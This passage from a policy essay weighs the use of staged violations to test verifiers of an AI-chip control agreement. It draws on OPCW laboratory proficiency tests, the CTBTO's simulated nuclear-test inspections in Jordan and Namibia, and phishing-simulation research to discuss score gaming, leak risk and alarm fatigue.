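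Most of this harm comes from publishing one number and rewarding people for it. For each broad class of breach, the regulator could instead publish how many probes she ran, how many were missed and the date, and name the classes she has not tested. She can also make the score harder to manipulate. In the OPCW's tests, laboratories don't know which chemicals to expect, and a laboratory that reports a chemical that isn't there gets an F, the lowest rating. Laboratories can't improve their scores by preparing for a short list or by reporting everything they can think of.

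Publishing nothing would also have drawbacks, since outsiders would have to rely on the chip maker's claims about its own software and smugglers would have less reason to fear the verifier. On balance the regulator should publish, provided that nobody's budget or bonus depends on the overall rate.

### Teaching people how to cheat

Each staged evasion teaches more people a method of cheating, and each one that goes undetected produces a record that the method works. Smugglers would pay for that record, and a former tester might sell it.

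The risk of helping real cheaters is greater for some kinds of test than for others. A smuggler learns nothing from the news that a regulator moved a chip to another country or unplugged it. Tests involving unapproved software or duplicate identities are more sensitive, so the regulator can insert test records instead. But a list of the breaches that went undetected is valuable to cheaters whichever methods it includes.

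The damage from a leak depends mainly on how quickly someone repairs the weakness. Suppose smugglers try to divert 1,000 chips a year, half by a route where the verifier catches 90 per cent and half by one where it catches 10 per cent. Without testing, 500 chips get away each year. Suppose the regulator then discovers the weak route at the start of the year, and a repair raises its detection rate to 90 per cent.

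| Repair takes | Chips that get away in the first year, no leak | With an immediate leak |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 200 | 300 |
| 6 months | 300 | 500 |
| 12 months | 500 | 900 |

If the finding leaks at once, every smuggler switches to the weak route until it is repaired. Even then, testing does more good than harm in the first year as long as the repair takes less than six months. Real repairs can take much longer. Some at TSA stalled for more than two years.

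The regulator can limit leaks by telling each tester only about his own cases and by delaying publication until the weakness is repaired. Harack and colleagues include "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" among their best practices for verification. The regulator could apply this by publishing how she chooses, seals and scores the probes while keeping the cases secret. But the people who have to repair a weakness must know about it, and secrecy can keep it from them, as it did with the restricted finding about shoes at American airports.

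No study appears to have measured how often covert tests teach real offenders a way to cheat, so any estimate of this risk is a guess. The case for testing is weakest where the method is hard to discover and nobody has the money or authority to fix the problem.

### Alarms that might be tests

Every probe that raises an alarm takes up time that an analyst could have spent on a real case. If probes are common, she may also start to assume that strange alarms are tests and stop taking them seriously.

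The probes would take a manageable amount of time under the plan for a fleet of 100,000 chips. If an analyst spends eight hours on each case, 236 probes take about 1,900 hours, or roughly one full-time job. The 930 false alarms that the verifier might have to investigate in a year would take about 7,400 hours, so the probes would add about a quarter to that workload. The proportion would be higher if the false-alarm rate turned out to be lower.

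Evidence on dismissed alarms is harder to find. The closest comes from companies that send employees simulated phishing emails, which imitate fraudsters' attempts to steal passwords. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long programme with more than 13,000 such emails. Employees had instructions to report anything suspicious to the security department. The researchers divided them at random into 30 groups, partly to make colleagues in the same department less likely to warn each other. Nobody saw the same email twice. A verifier with analysts in several offices could spread its probes in the same way.

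*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) warns that the results of these programmes are hard to interpret, because some people are always more likely to click than others and companies usually give training to those who have just clicked.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are careless and click on half of all test emails, while the rest never click. Fifty people click on the first email and attend a training course that has no effect. On the second email, 25 of those 50 click, so a manager could conclude that the course halved the problem. But only 25 of the 950 untrained employees click, or 2.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent of the trained ones, so the manager could also conclude that the course made people worse. A regulator faces the same problem if she retrains every analyst who misses a probe and then looks at how those analysts do next time. To learn whether retraining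 works, she has to choose at random who receives it.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* also concludes that testing more without teaching better may make the problem worse, which supports part of the objection. The most serious part remains unproven, because no phishing study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often employees dismiss a real attack as a test.

The regulator can discourage analysts from ignoring suspected tests by counting missed probes against them. An analyst who suspects a test then has a reason to investigate. She has a reason to ignore it only if missing it has no consequences, as in a fire drill where nobody checks who stayed at their desk. The risk that suspicion of a test will prevent action is greater among the people who act on her findings. For example, a manager may hesitate to call the police because the suspect could be a cover customer. The regulator should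 therefore let some probes run until the manager has made that decision.

She can also measure the effect directly, for example by randomly assigning half the analysts to receive a probe every month and the other half one every quarter, then comparing how many ordinary alarms each group closes without proof. If the monthly group closes more, she is testing too often.

### What rival states have accepted

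The plan in the last section relied on governments that agree to host tests. In an agreement between rivals, each state would have to let the other's agents set up false companies on its territory and break rules there. Each would suspect espionage and fear that the other would pass off real violations as tests. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept this. But they and other rivals have accepted staged violations of a different kind.

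The OPCW sends samples from real investigations only to laboratories it has designated. Each must show once a calendar year that it has kept its skills, usually by identifying chemicals that another laboratory has added to test samples. In the 2024–25 test, Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down prepared the samples and a Brazilian army laboratory evaluated the answers. One Chinese and two Russian laboratories earned the top rating.

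| Rating | What the laboratory did | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | Identified all eight chemicals with sufficient data | 7 |
| B | Identified seven | 5 |
| C | Identified more than it missed, but fewer than seven | 6 |
| D | Gave sufficient data for fewer than half | 5 |
| F | Reported a chemical that was not there | 0 |
| F* | Submitted no report in time | 1 |

The table leaves out Porton Down and the Brazilian laboratory, which both received an A for their work on the test.

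A laboratory succeeds if it scores two As and a B in its three most recent tests (OPCW 2023). One that falls short may be suspended or lose its designation, and the OPCW then stops sending it real samples (OPCW 2024). The rules for biomedical samples are stricter. Craig Brinkworth, who leads an Australian verification team, told Defence Connect that a laboratory designated for these loses that status if it fails any later test. In March 2026 the OPCW listed 29 designated laboratories for environmental samples, four of them temporarily suspended (OPCW 2026). A laboratory that makes a mistake must also explain the cause and its remedy in writing before it can take the next test.

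Participants in these tests know they are being tested but aren't told what the samples contain. The people who prepare the samples do know the contents. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California agreed on the chemicals with the OPCW before a 2004 test, according to *Results of LLNL's Participation in the 16th OPCW Proficiency Test*.

Real samples can be better disguised than test samples. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, another Livermore report, explains that test samples used to arrive in pairs, one marked as the sample and the other as the blank, which contains none of the chemicals. In a real investigation, a laboratory receives three unmarked containers, which hold the real sample, a blank to check for false alarms, and a control. In slides from 2026, Atas describes test sets that also have three parts, including a control that contains known chemicals. If the control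 in a real set does too, every real analysis includes a small planted violation that the chemists can't tell from the evidence by its label.

### A staged nuclear test in Jordan

The OPCW's tests begin when a sample reaches the laboratory, but the CTBTO's exercise in Jordan also tested whether inspectors would look in the right place. Mackby (2015), who attended as a technical observer, describes the exercise in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?*

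Forty inspectors had to search 1,000 square kilometres beside the Dead Sea for signs that an invented country, Maridia, had exploded a nuclear device underground. Senior experts from China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States wrote the scenario. They set off three chemical explosions to produce tremors and added radioactive gases to some samples before the laboratory analysed them. Only the control team knew the scenario in advance.

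The inspectors marked 29 areas of interest from the air and on the ground, and within ten days they were concentrating on two. A team playing Maridia's government insisted the tremor was an earthquake. It blamed the gases on a factory that makes medical isotopes, delayed the drilling machines for a few days and closed off part of an old quarry. The inspectors eventually found radioactive xenon and argon in soil gas from the quarry, which experts took as a strong sign of a nuclear explosion.

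Some inspectors missed obvious clues, and they took too few samples. A camera and several radiation detectors malfunctioned. Experts told Mackby that staff should have run the equipment more often while it was in storage, where faults can go unnoticed.

Everyone knew the exercise was a test. A brochure the CTBTO printed in 2013 already contained a timetable for each phase. But the inspectors did not know where the evidence was and could not be sure that Maridia was guilty. Bowyer (2015), in *Development and Implementation of Simulated Radionuclide Debris*, says the designers had to consider whether the event should be a violation or something the treaty allows.

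One discovery is weak evidence of the detection probability, partly because the control team intervened during the search to keep it within the scenario and make sure the exercise met its objectives. Kreek (2015), in *Improving the Realism of Future Exercises and Training of Inspectors*, judged the exercise a good test overall but criticised the use of small radioactive sources and barcodes in place of real fallout. The CTBTO spent $10 million on the exercise, and governments gave another $10 million in money and equipment, but it tested a whole inspection, including the arguments with the host, which a sample sent by post cannot do.

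The CTBTO repeated the exercise in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and with external evaluators, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) reports that this was only the third such exercise in 30 years. An external group of national experts again developed the scenario. Summers and Bramnik, in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, explain that the planners also wanted ways to speed up, disturb or steer the inspectors' work. Floyd told Chernenko that Russian experts were taking part, although Russia had withdrawn its ratification of the treaty in 2023. The CTBTO does not appear to have published results by early December.

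### What a chip agreement could borrow

In both cases, the rivals tested a shared verifier's staff, and nobody had to secretly test another state's honesty. An agreement on AI chips could use the same approach. Experts from all the member states would write the cases together, and each state would stage some of them on its own territory with its own chips. The joint verifier's analysts would receive the results mixed in with their ordinary alarms.

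| Test | Do the people tested know it is a test? | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW test samples | Yes | Which chemicals are present |
| Control in a set of real OPCW samples | They know that sets contain one | Which container holds it |
| Field exercise in Jordan | Yes | Where the evidence is, and whether there was a violation |
| Possible chip test | They know that some alarms each year are planted | Which ones |

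Each state would prefer a verifier that is good at detecting cheating in other countries but bad at detecting its own, so a host allowed to choose its own test cases would probably choose easy ones. Its rivals should choose them instead. Analysts from the host country should not handle the cases staged there, because they could be warned by their government. A sealed list of tests, with every member holding a copy of the fingerprints, would stop a host from passing off a real diversion as a test. Inspectors would also have to see the chips again after the test.

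The three unmarked containers would also be useful. A joint laboratory examining a suspicious chip could receive two others with it, one that runs approved software and one that the testers know does not. A laboratory that failed to tell those two apart would have to repeat its work before anyone relied on its verdict. Laboratories that failed repeatedly could lose their designation, as they do at the OPCW.

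Neither organisation offers a precedent for using undercover buyers in a rival's territory. A joint programme could therefore show whether analysts notice a chip that has moved, but not whether a reseller in a rival state would sell chips to a shell company. Each government would have to run that test on its own resellers, and the others would have little reason to trust the results unless they could choose some of the cases and observe the tests.
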